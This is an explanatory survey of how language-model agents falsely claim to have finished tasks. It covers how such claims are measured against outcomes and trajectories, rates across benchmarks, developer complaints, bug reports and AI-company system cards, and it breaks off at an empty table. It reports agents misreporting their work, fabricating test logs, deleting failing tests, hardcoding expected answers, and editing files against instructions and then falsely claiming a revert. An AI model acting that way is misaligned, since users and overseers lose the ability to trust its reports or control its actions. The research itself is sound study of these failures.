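# Premature declarations of task completion by language-model agents

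## How an agent ends a task and what makes its completion claim false

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, calling tools and reading what they return until it stops. Companies use agents to write software, handle customer-service requests and operate computers. Agents often end a task and report success when the work is unfinished or broken. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer about a $686 refund that does not appear in the airline's database.

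Researchers have several names for false completion claims ("false success", "illusory completion", "overclaiming", "premature termination"). The names don't all refer to the same thing, but the practical worry is much the same. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow an agent's every action, so its closing report becomes the main account of what changed. Unlike a crash, a false report of success may go unnoticed until someone has relied on it.

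### One run, from request to verdict

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a date parser, update the documentation to match, and run the tests. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model this request, and the model replies with a tool call, such as one to open a file. The harness checks that the call is well formed, runs it, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the conversation back to the model, which replies with the next call. This loop repeats until something ends it. After dozens of rounds, it has produced a long record of messages, calls and results, called the trajectory.

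*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has 25 simulated robot-manipulation tasks. An attempt ends when the agent calls a tool named `done`, exhausts a budget, or meets another fixed condition, such as the conversation no longer fitting the model's context window (the most text it can process at once) even after the harness has condensed older turns. The `done` call records the agent's own judgment of whether it completed the task. A hidden verifier then scores what physically happened. It checks the final state of the scene for 21 tasks and looks for a required event during the run for the other four. The agent never learns the verdict, so its judgment stays independent of the score and researchers can compare the two.

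A customer-service agent typically ends a task with a message in ordinary prose. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks such as email and payments, the agent instead makes a last call that writes `success` or `fail` into a status field. Advani examined AppWorld's published runs and found that two of the four agent designs wrote `success` every time they finished, regardless of the outcome. He dropped both designs from the analysis because a status that never varies can't show how the agent assessed its work. He also excluded 3,120 runs that had stopped without writing any status.

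An agent's decision to stop is therefore separate from the claim it makes when it stops, even when a single call does both. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studies agents comparable to *CodeActionBench*'s robots. The agents in the study act in simulated physical environments and end a run by issuing a report. Some reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the run, and the study's behavioural data aren't enough to determine which.

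### The possible outcomes

The date-parser request can end in at least six ways.

| What happened to the work | How the run ended | What the agent reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixed, documentation updated, tests run | Agent stopped | All three parts are done | True completion claim |
| Parser still fails on some dates | Agent stopped | All three parts are done | False completion claim |
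| Parser still fails on some dates | Agent stopped | The fix does not work yet | Honest failure |
| Bug fixed, tests run, documentation untouched | Agent stopped | An account of the fix and the tests, with no word on the documentation | Silent omission |
| Bug half fixed | Harness cut the run off at its budget | Nothing | No claim to judge |
| All three parts finished | Agent kept re-reading files until the budget ran out | Nothing | Finished work, not recognised as finished |

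An agent makes a premature stop when it ends a run with work left and budget to do it, whatever it then reports. This includes an agent that admits its fix doesn't work when ten more tool calls might have repaired it. Stopping there wastes the developer's time, but the developer at least knows the fix doesn't work.

The "honest failure" class is also broader than its name suggests. Advani puts a run in it if the closing message admits inability, hands the customer to a human, or ends with a question such as "shall I proceed?". An agent that stops to ask permission has not admitted failure, so the label means only that the agent did not claim a result that doesn't exist.

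Silent omission is hard to classify. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) give it its own category in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review collections of files and used the tool calls to check whether any content from each file had reached the model. They sorted the incomplete reviews into admissions (the agent disclosed the gap), omissions (it didn't mention the gap) and explicit overclaims (it said it had covered everything). They call both omissions and overclaims "misleading".

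Whether an omission makes a completion claim false seems to depend on how the run ends. A status field set to `success` covers the omitted documentation whether or not the agent mentions it. A prose summary that covers only the parser and the tests contains no false sentence, but the developer wrongly infers from it that the whole task is done. Smyth and colleagues have a fairly strong case for calling this misleading in their experiment, because their prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. The case would be weaker with a vaguer request.

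### Two standards of falsity

Advani tests completion claims against outcomes using tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a program compares the final state of the environment with the state the task required. A run counts as a false success if the two states differ and the agent claims in its closing message to have completed an action.

The other test compares the agent's claim with its own trajectory. Smyth and colleagues say an agent overclaims when its final response reports work that its transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. The quality of the delivered work does not affect this judgment. They apply the rule leniently, counting a file as touched if a single line unique to it appears anywhere in the tool results, so an agent that only skimmed a file does not count as overclaiming when it says it read it.

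The outcome test and the trajectory test can disagree in either direction. Suppose the agent repairs the date parser and updates the documentation, runs only the parser's own tests, and reports that the full suite passes. The developer then runs the full suite, and it does pass. The claim is correct under the outcome test, but it is an overclaim under the trajectory test because the agent reported a test run that never took place.

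Yang and colleagues describe a real session in which an agent made the edit it reported, but its claim about the result was false. A user reported missing-table errors in a database. The agent added calls to set up the tables and declared that the tables would now exist before anything queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its set-up routine only when challenged, and found that the routine discarded every block of SQL (the language of database commands) because each block began with a comment. A check for unperformed work would not have caught this false claim, since the agent had made the edit.

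One could object that the routine's code already contradicted the claim, if the agent had the code in view. The line between evidence that is present and evidence that someone would have to work out isn't sharp. Yang and colleagues deal with this by adding a middle category for claims whose scope or certainty goes beyond what the records establish, which they separate from claims that the records contradict. They note that a gap in support does not prove a claim false, and that a missing test alone is not enough to call a report unfaithful.

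Many claims fail both tests. In one example from *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour, an email tool returns a sending failure and the agent tells the user that the email was sent. In another, three files upload and two fail, but the agent reports all five as uploaded. The evidence against a claim can also be visual. *RUIBench* (2026) covers agents that operate robots through Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI. A fresh judge, given only the final camera frames that the agent had already received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

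Judging a completion claim by outcome requires a verifier that can inspect the result, and faults in the verifier can make the judgment wrong. The instructions in *CodeActionBench* state the goal but not the verifier's thresholds, so an agent could in principle place an object slightly off, reasonably call the task done, and have the claim scored as false. Judging by trajectory avoids this problem but requires a complete log. Because some agents delegate to subagents, Smyth and colleagues also had to collect the subagents' session records to determine what the agents had read.

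The developer with the broken date parser cares about the outcome, but the trajectory standard is arguably more informative for someone deciding whether to accept agents' reports without rechecking them. An agent that invents a test run and happens to be right will not always be right.

### Intent, ordinary error and tampering

Neither standard requires an intent to deceive. Smyth and colleagues say that their criterion needs no inference about intent, and they neither pressured nor instructed their agents to lie. They contrast their work with studies of strategic deception, in which researchers give a model a goal to protect or a misdeed to conceal. They also distinguish overclaiming from hallucination, the general tendency of language models to produce false statements. Researchers judge a hallucination against the model's input or world knowledge, but they can check an overclaim against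 tool records already in the agent's context.

Ordinary error is harder to separate from false completion claims, at least by the outcome standard. An agent that writes a faulty patch and then reports the bug as fixed has made both an error and a false completion claim, even if it had every reason to think the patch was good. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, sorts the runs in which the agent declared completion and failed verification. In the largest group (45.1%), the agent had produced the required file, record or device state with something wrong in it. The other groups were omitted subgoals, confusion about which device or location to use, results that the agent never confirmed would persist, and final conditions that held on only some of the devices. "Premature" is therefore a slightly misleading word for false completion claims as a whole, because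 in many of these runs the agent did carry out the last step but got it wrong.

*HINTBench* sensibly judges an action and the later report of it separately when they occur at different steps. If an agent with read-only access tries to edit a title, it has made a mistake about what it can do. If the interface returns a permission error and the agent then announces that the title has changed, it commits a second fault, and only this one is a false report.

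Tampering with tests is a different problem, because the agent's report can be literally true. An agent that deletes a failing date-parser test and then reports that all tests pass has corrupted the evidence, and a verifier that runs the same test files will get the same result. If the verifier runs its own copy of the original tests, the deleted test fails and the run also counts as a false completion claim.

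Cao and colleagues use the term "corrupt success" for runs that reach the right end state by a forbidden route, such as skipping a required policy check or fabricating a communication. Advani distinguishes these from his own subject. If completion claims are judged by outcome, the two categories cannot overlap, because corrupt successes pass and the runs in Advani's category fail. They can overlap under the trajectory standard, because an agent that reports a policy check it skipped has overclaimed even if the end state is right.

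### Failure taxonomies and the opposite error

Taxonomies of agent failure mostly classify how an agent stops and don't address its claim to have finished. The best-known early one is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) after studying teams of agents built on GPT-4o and Claude 3, models that are now several generations old. It lists "premature termination" as one failure mode and being unaware of the conditions for termination as another. Later taxonomies still refer to it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which concerns agents that do not share a workspace, matches MAST's premature termination to an agent filing its result while a request is still outstanding.

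Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELDA*, reviewed 55 studies and defined 36 types of exception. One is "stopping too early", in which an agent terminates before it has executed all logically required steps, although nothing has explicitly failed. They attribute it to premature judgment from partial signs of success. In their example, taken from the MAST paper, a team produces a design document and halts, so the agents responsible for building and checking the product never start.

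Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, turn the idea into a formal condition. Let `H` be the full history of a run, `endReq(H)` the end conditions extracted from it, and `output_last` the content of the last step. Premature termination has occurred when

`¬ goalMet(output_last, endReq(H))`

that is, when the final output does not meet the end conditions. A language model, prompted as a judge, decides whether `goalMet` holds.

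The formula tests the agent's output rather than the state of the world, so a well-written report of a fix that doesn't work could satisfy it. The end conditions can also include required format labels such as "Confidence", and an agent that finished the work but left out that label could count as having terminated prematurely. The formula doesn't depend on what the agent said about its progress, so an honest admission of failure and a false claim of success can both violate it.

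Bi and colleagues also define the opposite error, "termination miss", in which an agent keeps reasoning or calling tools after producing its final answer. This usually just wastes computation, though an agent that keeps editing a finished patch could presumably break it.

*Done, But Not Sure* documents cases in which an agent reaches the goal but never gives a final answer. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal state in 399 episodes and failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly issuing further navigation commands instead. Running short of budget does not seem to be the main reason, since the agents kept going after they had met the goal. On a strict reading, these runs do not meet Bi and colleagues' formal condition, which counts activity as surplus only after the agent has produced its final output.

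## How often agents claim success on failed benchmark tasks

Four rates can describe how often agents falsely claim to have completed a task, and they can differ by a factor of five or more on the same runs.

### Four rates from one set of runs

Advani's study of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, covers 9,876 runs by eight models. The agents failed 1,730 of those runs and claimed success on 616 (36%) of the failed ones.

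| Rate | Formula | Question it answers | Value on tau2-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims per run | `C / N` | How often does handing over a task end in a false report? | 6.2% |
| False claims per failure | `C / F` | When a run fails, how often does the agent call it a success? | 35.6% |
| False claims per completion claim | `C / (C + T)` | How often is a report of success wrong? | about 7% |
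| Honest-failure rate | `H / F` | When a run fails, how often does the agent say so? | at most 64.4% |

The 7% figure is based on the assumption that all 8,146 successful runs ended with a claim of success. Advani classified closing messages only for failed runs, so if some successful runs ended without a claim, the true figure is slightly higher. The data give only an upper limit for the honest-failure rate, because the other 1,114 failures include runs with ambiguous closing messages.

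The same 616 runs therefore support both "more than a third of failures" and "about one run in sixteen". A customer who has just read that a refund went through would want the rate per completion claim, while a company deciding whether to give an agent a thousand tasks would want the rate per run. Papers tend to report false claims per failure first. That rate describes the agent's behaviour well enough, but users can't apply it directly because they don't yet know which runs failed.

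### Labelling by closing message

Advani labelled the failed runs by searching each closing message for two sets of phrases. The completion set includes "successfully", "has been", "you're all set" and a refund followed by a dollar amount. The failure set includes "I cannot", "I am unable", hand-offs and requests for permission. A run counts as a false success if its closing message matches only the completion set, an honest failure if it matches only the failure set, and ambiguous if it matches both or neither.

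To check these labels, a human annotator classified 200 failed runs, half labelled false success and half honest failure, without seeing the patterns' labels. The annotator and the patterns agreed on 91.5% of the runs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). GPT-5, as a second annotator, agreed with the human on 83.5%. The human confirmed 92 of the 100 false successes. If the same proportion holds for all 616 runs labelled false success, about 567 are correctly labelled, or 33% of failures.

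This check can only find runs that the patterns wrongly counted as false successes. It can't show how many false claims the patterns missed, because Advani left ambiguous runs out of the sample. For example, the patterns would miss a false "I've cancelled your flight", which matches neither set. They would also miss "Your flight has been cancelled, but I am unable to process the refund" if the flight were still booked, because the message matches both sets and would count as ambiguous. The patterns can also mistake a refusal for a claim of success, since "Your request has been declined" matches the completion set, but the human check suggests that such errors are fairly rare.

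*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes shared infrastructure for agent benchmarks, defines the category differently from Advani, so the two sets of counts aren't comparable. It applies the label "False Success Claim" only if the agent declared the task done after seeing some positive evidence for its work, such as a passing assertion, and the verifier then scored the task zero. An agent that tells a customer "you're all set" without any such evidence falls outside that label but inside Advani's. If the evidence came from tests supplied with the task, the paper uses a different label.

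### Differences between models and domains

GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success on 13% of the tasks it failed, the lowest rate of the eight models, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate, 79%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the six in between. These rates cover only each model's own failures, so they don't show which model misled customers most often. The companies have since released newer models.

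Qwen3-Max-Thinking is trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani read its reasoning traces and concluded that the model uses them to justify declaring a task complete instead of checking the state of the database. He notes that the traces averaged 1,274 characters in its false successes, against 486 for other models, but the gap may only mean that Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes more in general. Comparing the length of its traces in false successes and in failures it admitted would give better evidence.

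The share of failures with false claims differs even more between domains. It was 45% in airline support and 48% in retail, where only the agent can change the records. In telecom, where the simulated customer can also act on the environment and check its state, it was 3%, or 15 runs. Telecom accounts for somewhat over 400 of the 1,730 failures, which lowers the overall share to 35.6%.

Advani suggests that agents may make fewer false claims when the customer can check the result. He offers this as a hypothesis because only one of his domains has such a customer. Another possible explanation is his list of completion phrases. It includes several about bookings, orders and refunds, so a false claim to have restored a phone's data connection might be more likely to be classed as ambiguous. The human check would not have caught this because it excluded ambiguous runs.

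Scoring also differs by domain. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) describes the scoring rules in tau2-bench's October 2025 release. An airline or retail run passes only if the final database matches the one that a reference set of actions would produce and the agent has told the customer any required information. Telecom runs are instead checked with assertions about the environment, and 20 of the 114 tasks also check for required actions. A stray change elsewhere in the records will fail an airline run, but a telecom run can still pass if it satisfies its assertions. Airline and retail failures therefore probably include more runs in which the agent did what it claimed but got something else wrong than telecom failures do.

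Rates from different releases of tau2-bench should also be kept separate. The March 2026 release changed the scoring of some retail tasks by adding statements for a language model to judge. It also changed the reference actions or customer scenarios of some airline and retail tasks but kept the same task identifiers.

### What a failing score establishes

Advani's abstract describes false success as a claim of completion when the environment shows that "the action did not occur". A zero score alone can't establish that the claimed action did not occur. For example, an agent might cancel the right booking, refund the wrong card, and close with "your booking has been cancelled". The cancellation did occur, so the run doesn't fit Advani's description, but there is a case for counting it because the task failed and the customer may well believe it is done.

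Some runs are marked as failed even though the agent did nothing wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tool-calling benchmarks, describes a tau2-bench run in which a customer wanted to cancel two reservations and know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent completed all five expected actions, left the database in the required state, and correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708. The evaluator failed the run because the final response did not contain "1628". If the agent had also said that the reservations "have been cancelled", Advani's patterns would have labelled the run a false success.

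Verifiers can also pass runs that should fail. *Veritas* (2026) tested the official tau2-bench verifier on deliberately flawed runs. On 33 tasks, the verifier rejected an agent that did nothing, but it accepted at least one near-miss, such as a run that skipped a required step or got one value off by one. On average, it caught only 53% of the near-misses on these tasks. On some other tasks, it could not distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing. When an agent claims success after a near-miss that the verifier accepts, the claim is counted as true, so some of Advani's 8,146 successes may also contain false claims.

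It's hard to say which error is larger. For *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), reviewers took 150 runs that five computer-use benchmarks had scored as failures and decided for each whether the agent had failed, the evaluator had erred, the task was broken, or the evidence was insufficient. They diagnosed what the agent did wrong only after making that decision. The same review of Advani's 616 runs would show how many of the claims were really false, though it would also have to cover some passing runs to find the false claims he missed.

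### The AppWorld replication

AppWorld has a status field, so claims of success can be counted without interpreting agents' messages. In the two agent designs that Advani kept, 75.8% of failed runs with a status were marked `success`. The rate ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder, with GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo in between. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

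The two designs wrote `success` 2,014 times and `fail` 454 times. Advani's 75.8% corresponds to 1,425 false successes in 1,879 failed runs, which leaves 589 correct reports of success. A `success` from these agents was wrong about 71% of the time, ten times the rate on tau2-bench. Much of that difference comes from how often the agents failed, because even an agent that always claims success will seldom be wrong if it seldom fails.

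Of the 3,120 excluded runs without a status, 1,042 came from the two designs that Advani kept. If all 1,042 failed, false claims would make up 49% of failures instead of 75.8%. Both percentages are valid, but a reader comparing AppWorld with another benchmark needs to know whether the other benchmark's figure counts runs without a status as failures.

Advani also breaks the rate down by app. It was highest for Spotify (94.5%) and the note-taking app SimpleNote (91.9%), and lowest for Amazon (65.2%). He points out that Amazon tasks require a concrete change, such as placing an order, which makes failure harder to hide. Spotify and SimpleNote tasks mostly involve reading, so an agent can more plausibly claim completion without having changed anything.

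The rate of false success claims among failures fell with difficulty, from 88.2% on the easiest tasks to 76.0% on the middle level and 70.1% on the hardest. False claims per run could still rise with difficulty, because agents presumably fail hard tasks more often. These percentages also exclude runs that stopped without a status, which may be more common on hard tasks.

On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks, the agents that falsely claimed success had made more calls, averaging 51 compared with 34. Many of the agents that made false claims on easy tasks seem to have stopped too early, whereas false claims on hard tasks tended to follow a long effort.

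### When the share rises and the rate falls

An experiment in *RUIBench* shows how far the two measures can diverge. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, controlled simulated robots in three ways, with 90 runs for each: issuing one action per reply, sending a fixed sequence of actions, or writing a short program that could observe the scene and adjust.

| How the agent issued actions | Failed runs | False claims | False claims per failure | False claims per run |
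|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action per reply | 38 | 27 | 71.1% | 30.0% |
| Fixed sequence | 31 | 24 | 77.4% | 26.7% |
| Program | 22 | 19 | 86.4% | 21.1% |

When the agent wrote programs, it falsely claimed success in a larger share of its failed runs. It still made fewer false claims overall, because it failed less often. The share may have risen because writing programs helped the agent succeed in some runs where it would have noticed its failure, but not in those where it wouldn't have.

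When *RUIBench* instead had the harness check grasps and placements and automatically retry the ones that failed, false claims per failure fell from 87.5% to 75.0%. But the number of false claims rose from 14 to 15 over 60 runs in each condition, because failures rose from 16 to 20. These samples are too small to show that the retries did harm, but the lower percentage is not evidence that users would see fewer false reports.

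More capable models also get to the point of claiming success more often, because they run out of steps less often. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that operate computers, ran each model 600 times. Gemini 3.5 Flash hit the step limit in 535 runs and completed 18 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra hit it in 6 and completed 172. But 419 of Astra's runs ended with a required action missing or a deliverable incomplete, compared with 45 of Gemini's. *CLASHarness* does not record what the agents said, so it is unknown how many of these runs included a false claim of success.

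*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks that use professional engineering software and lets them end a run by declaring `DONE` or `FAIL`. In most failed runs, the agent either declared completion on files that then failed verification or reached the turn limit. As models improve, some runs that would have reached the turn limit will probably end in a false claim of success instead. The share of failures with such a claim would then rise even if models were no less willing to report failure.

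### Rates for current models

Several benchmarks from late 2026 record whether the agent claims success, without telling it whether it succeeded. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 341 tasks in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a small program can check step by step. Each agent finished by reporting the problem solved or unsolved, and an independent checker graded the proof. Lyu and colleagues and *RUIBench* both used simulated robots. Their published counts and percentages give all four rates, or limits on them, for three recent models.

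| Benchmark | Agent | Per run | Per failure | Per completion claim | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnal and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 0.6% | 3.3% | 0.7% | 96.7% |
| Arnal and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Lyu and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 4.0% | 15.0% | 5.3% | 70.0% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | 17.3% | 34.2% | 26.5% | 36.8% |
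| Lyu and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 14.7% | 26.8% | 26.8% | 29.3% |
| *RUIBench* | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 20.0% | 70.9% | 21.8% | at most 29.1% |
| *RUIBench* | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 24.6% | 82.1% | 26.0% | at most 17.9% |

GPT-6 Astra falsely claims success on 3% to 71% of the tasks it fails, depending on the benchmark. The gaps between models on any one of these benchmarks are much smaller. A model's false claim rate therefore means very little unless the task is also specified.

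The rates in the Lean tasks were very low for other models too. Across nine models, Arnal and colleagues found 10 false reports of "solved" in 2,969 recorded reports, although the agents failed 1,369 runs. The likely reason is that the agents could run Lean on their complete proofs before reporting. This check was very close to the one used to grade them, and few real tasks come with anything comparable.

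The gap between the two robot benchmarks is harder to explain. Lyu and colleagues recorded only 20 failures by Astra, 3 of them with false claims of success. That is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 38%, still well below 71%. The tasks differ, and so does the way a run ends. Lyu and colleagues' agents call `done` whether they have finished or are stuck, and report which in a field. In *RUIBench* the agent must either declare completion or give up. Agents may be more likely to admit failure by entering "false" in a field than by choosing to give up, but neither benchmark tested this.

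Runs that end without a claim also complicate the comparison between harnesses. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed success in 26.8% of its failed runs under Claude Code and 34.2% under the reference harness. But it hit a budget limit before making any claim in 18 of its 41 failed runs under Claude Code, and in 11 of 38 under the reference harness. Excluding these runs, as Advani did for AppWorld, makes both rates 48%. Claude Sonnet 5 made no explicit claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, so almost nothing is known about how well it judges its own success.

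In *RUIBench*, Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way. Looking again isn't sufficient, though. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) tested agents that relied on outside services to carry out deletion jobs and placement jobs with a deadline. In 56 placement trials without injected faults, the services missed the required outcome 23 times, and the agents accepted 21 of those failures as done, or 91% of failures and 38% of all runs.

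In 20 of these 21 cases, the agent had read something back before reporting. Sometimes what it read contradicted its report. In other cases, it saw that the service had accepted the job, or saw a summary of a directory, but neither shows whether the job was finished. Some jobs did finish, but after the deadline, so the agent was wrong only about the timing.

### Reports of failure

Agents are much more reliable when they report failure than when they claim success. In Arnal and colleagues' data, no model reported "unsolved" for a proof that the checker accepted. In the three configurations shown above from Lyu and colleagues, the agents reported failure on only 2 of 126 successful attempts. The AppWorld counts imply that those agents never wrote `fail` on a task they had passed.

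*AgentSWE* (2026) found the same asymmetry with a different test. It asks coding agents to build or improve other agents, then compares each coding agent's final report with the record of what it did. This is closer to how Smyth and colleagues count overclaims than to a comparison with outcomes. The nine reports that conflicted with the record all claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. In one of the nine conflicting reports, GPT-5.6 Sol said its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

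An agent can correctly report that it hasn't solved a problem and still be capable of solving it with more work. Arnal and colleagues' harness sent GPT-6 Astra back to work on 13 problems it had reported early on as "unsolved", and Astra then proved 12 of them.

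## False completion claims in real use and in developers' own tests

Most real work lacks the verifier that benchmarks have, so evidence about false completion claims in real use comes mainly from developers who noticed one and complained, and from AI companies that test their models on past traffic.

### Complaints during coding sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, drawn from 1,639 code repositories and dating from September 2024 to April 2026. The developers had either published their chat histories alongside their code or agreed to let a tool log their sessions publicly.

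Tang and colleagues looked for "misalignment", which they define as a breakdown that led the developer to object or correct the agent. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted 29,896 candidate episodes. In a second pass, it checked them against the quoted evidence and kept 16,118. It then gave each episode one or more labels. The label "inaccurate self-reporting", which covers agents that claimed success, completion or readiness too early, was applied to 22.58% of episodes. For example, an agent might say that a deployment succeeded when the developer's next message shows that it didn't.

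The 22.58% figure for misreported work is a share of episodes, not sessions, and comes to about 3,640 episodes. Many sessions contain no episodes, so even if each of the 3,640 came from a different session, they would cover only 17.7% of sessions. Some sessions contain several, so the share of sessions with a recorded complaint of this kind is probably well below that.

The share of sessions with a false claim could still be higher, because a claim counts as an episode only if someone challenged it. The developer may have believed a false claim, or noticed the problem and fixed the code without comment. The share could also be lower, because two experts judged only 93% of a sample of 200 episodes to be genuine. GPT-5.4's symptom labels matched the experts' in 84% of a smaller sample. Tang and colleagues had the conversations but no independent check of whether the software worked, so nobody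 can calculate any of the four benchmark rates from their data.

In 27.56% of the self-reporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction. For example, it might report that it had met the developer's condition when a required file was visibly missing. Many of these reports would probably fail the trajectory test as well as the outcome test. For about half of the self-reporting episodes, GPT-5.4 could not determine a cause from the log.

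The choice of denominator also changes the comparison between code-editor agents and command-line agents. The last two rows of the table are calculated from Tang and colleagues' published counts and percentages.

| Inaccurate self-reporting | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Share of misalignment episodes | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Episodes per 100 sessions | about 17 | about 18 |
| Episodes per 100 developer messages | about 2.7 | about 1.4 |

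False completion claims make up a larger share of complaints about command-line agents than about agents in editors, but they occur about as often per session and half as often per message. The per-message figure somewhat understates the problem on the command line, because developers tend to delegate broader tasks there and each message may set off more work. The share depends on how much else developers complain about. Complaints about faulty code, for instance, make up 22.89% of episodes in editors and only 8.49% on the command line.

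Tang and colleagues report that inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of misalignment between February 2025 and April 2026, but this doesn't establish that the problem worsened. The share rose in both editor and command-line sessions, but neither rise was statistically significant. Command-line sessions, which have a higher share, became more common later in the period, and this probably explains part of the overall rise. Overall misalignment also became less frequent per developer message, so false reports may have become less frequent too.

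The data can't show which company's models report most accurately. One of the two collections doesn't record which model the developer used, and in the other, Claude models wrote 94.9% of the annotated responses.

Agents seldom seem to correct such problems unprompted. Among the 1,504 episodes of any kind with a visible resolution, the agent corrected the problem unprompted in 2.99% and after the developer objected in 91.49%. These figures partly reflect the definition of an episode, which requires the developer to object or correct the agent, so the sample would not normally include a false report that the agent noticed and fixed before the developer said anything.

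### Bug reports

Bug reports describe individual cases in more detail but give even less information about how often they occur. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 public reports from the GitHub repositories of 13 coding tools and models, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which reports described a safety failure during ordinary use. Human reviewers then read the 789 that remained and confirmed 547.

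Three of their categories concern false reports. "Deception" (86 incidents) means the agent claimed to have done or investigated something without evidence that it had. "Fabrication" (53) means the agent also forged evidence, such as a test log. "False assurance" (50) means the agent presented a flawed or unverified solution with great confidence, as when one agent called code production-ready after introducing 16 serious security vulnerabilities. Al Hasan and Biswas say they use these names to describe the agents' output, without implying anything about intent.

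One incident can fall into several categories, so the three counts can't be added to get a total. Between 86 and 189 of the 547 incidents (16% to 35%) fell into at least one of the three categories. Deception is close to the trajectory standard because it concerns work that the agent claimed to have done but apparently hadn't. An incident of false assurance may not involve any unperformed work.

In September 2025, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live web service without modifying anything existing. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent said it had reverted the file and that a comparison of versions showed no changes. The developer reported that the changes were still there. A separate addition by the agent then crashed the service and forced an emergency rollback.

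The developer in that case could check the file straight away. Another developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a small development dataset and learned only six months later, from a $2,400 bill, that the agent had chosen an enterprise-grade database. The agent had appeared to complete the task and had not warned about the cost. The case shows how long a defect can go unnoticed in work that looks finished, though it may not be a false completion claim in the strict sense, since the infrastructure did exist.

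Dividing any of these counts by 16,586 would not give a failure rate for agents, because 16,586 is the number of reports people chose to file, including feature requests and installation problems. Nobody knows how many tasks the same tools completed without a report. People are also more likely to report a serious failure than a trivial one, which may partly explain why Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 incidents high or critical in severity.

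They also reviewed 185 research papers on failures of AI-generated code and found none that covered deception, fabrication or false assurance. Their main search ended in December 2025, before most work on agents' false completion claims appeared.

### OpenAI's tests on simulated traffic

AI companies can search far more conversations than outside researchers, and they can read a model's private reasoning, but they also choose what to count and publish. OpenAI has published several relevant comparisons in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model.

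OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results from a method called deployment simulation. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow it to use their data, removed the final reply from each, and had GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the new family, write a replacement. An automated judge then labelled the replies for misbehaviour. "Misrepresenting work completion" was about 30% less common in GPT-5.6 Sol's replies than in replies GPT-5.5 generated the same way.

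The direction of that change is more certain than its size. OpenAI tested many categories at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1) without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the changes it flagged could be due to chance. When it compared simulated GPT-5.5 conversations with real ones, misbehaviour rates typically differed by a factor of 1.5, which is slightly larger than the reported improvement. Some of that error should cancel out, because the improvement was measured between two simulations. ChatGPT conversations also aren't necessarily agent runs, so the result may not apply to long coding tasks.

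OpenAI also simulated coding work by its own employees. A second model imitated the tools, because rerunning real commands could change real systems, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" as an example of usually low-severity behaviour, but its published comparison focuses on severity 3. It reserves that rating for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Most false completion claims would therefore fall outside the comparison. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the longest bar in OpenAI's chart represents 0.251% of coding tasks, but that figure is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.6 Sol overclaimed.

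OpenAI describes one clear case of overclaiming. GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although its reasoning showed that it knew it had not. When a user challenged it, the model found that the script assigned the expected answer instead of deriving it from the integral.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a test of "coding deception", which counts misleading statements in a model's final response, including false reports of completed actions or of verification. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the models needed to search the web but had no working search tool, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

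OpenAI's comparisons differ in both their traffic and what they count:

| Models | Traffic or tasks | What OpenAI counted | Newer model compared with older |
|---|---|---|---|
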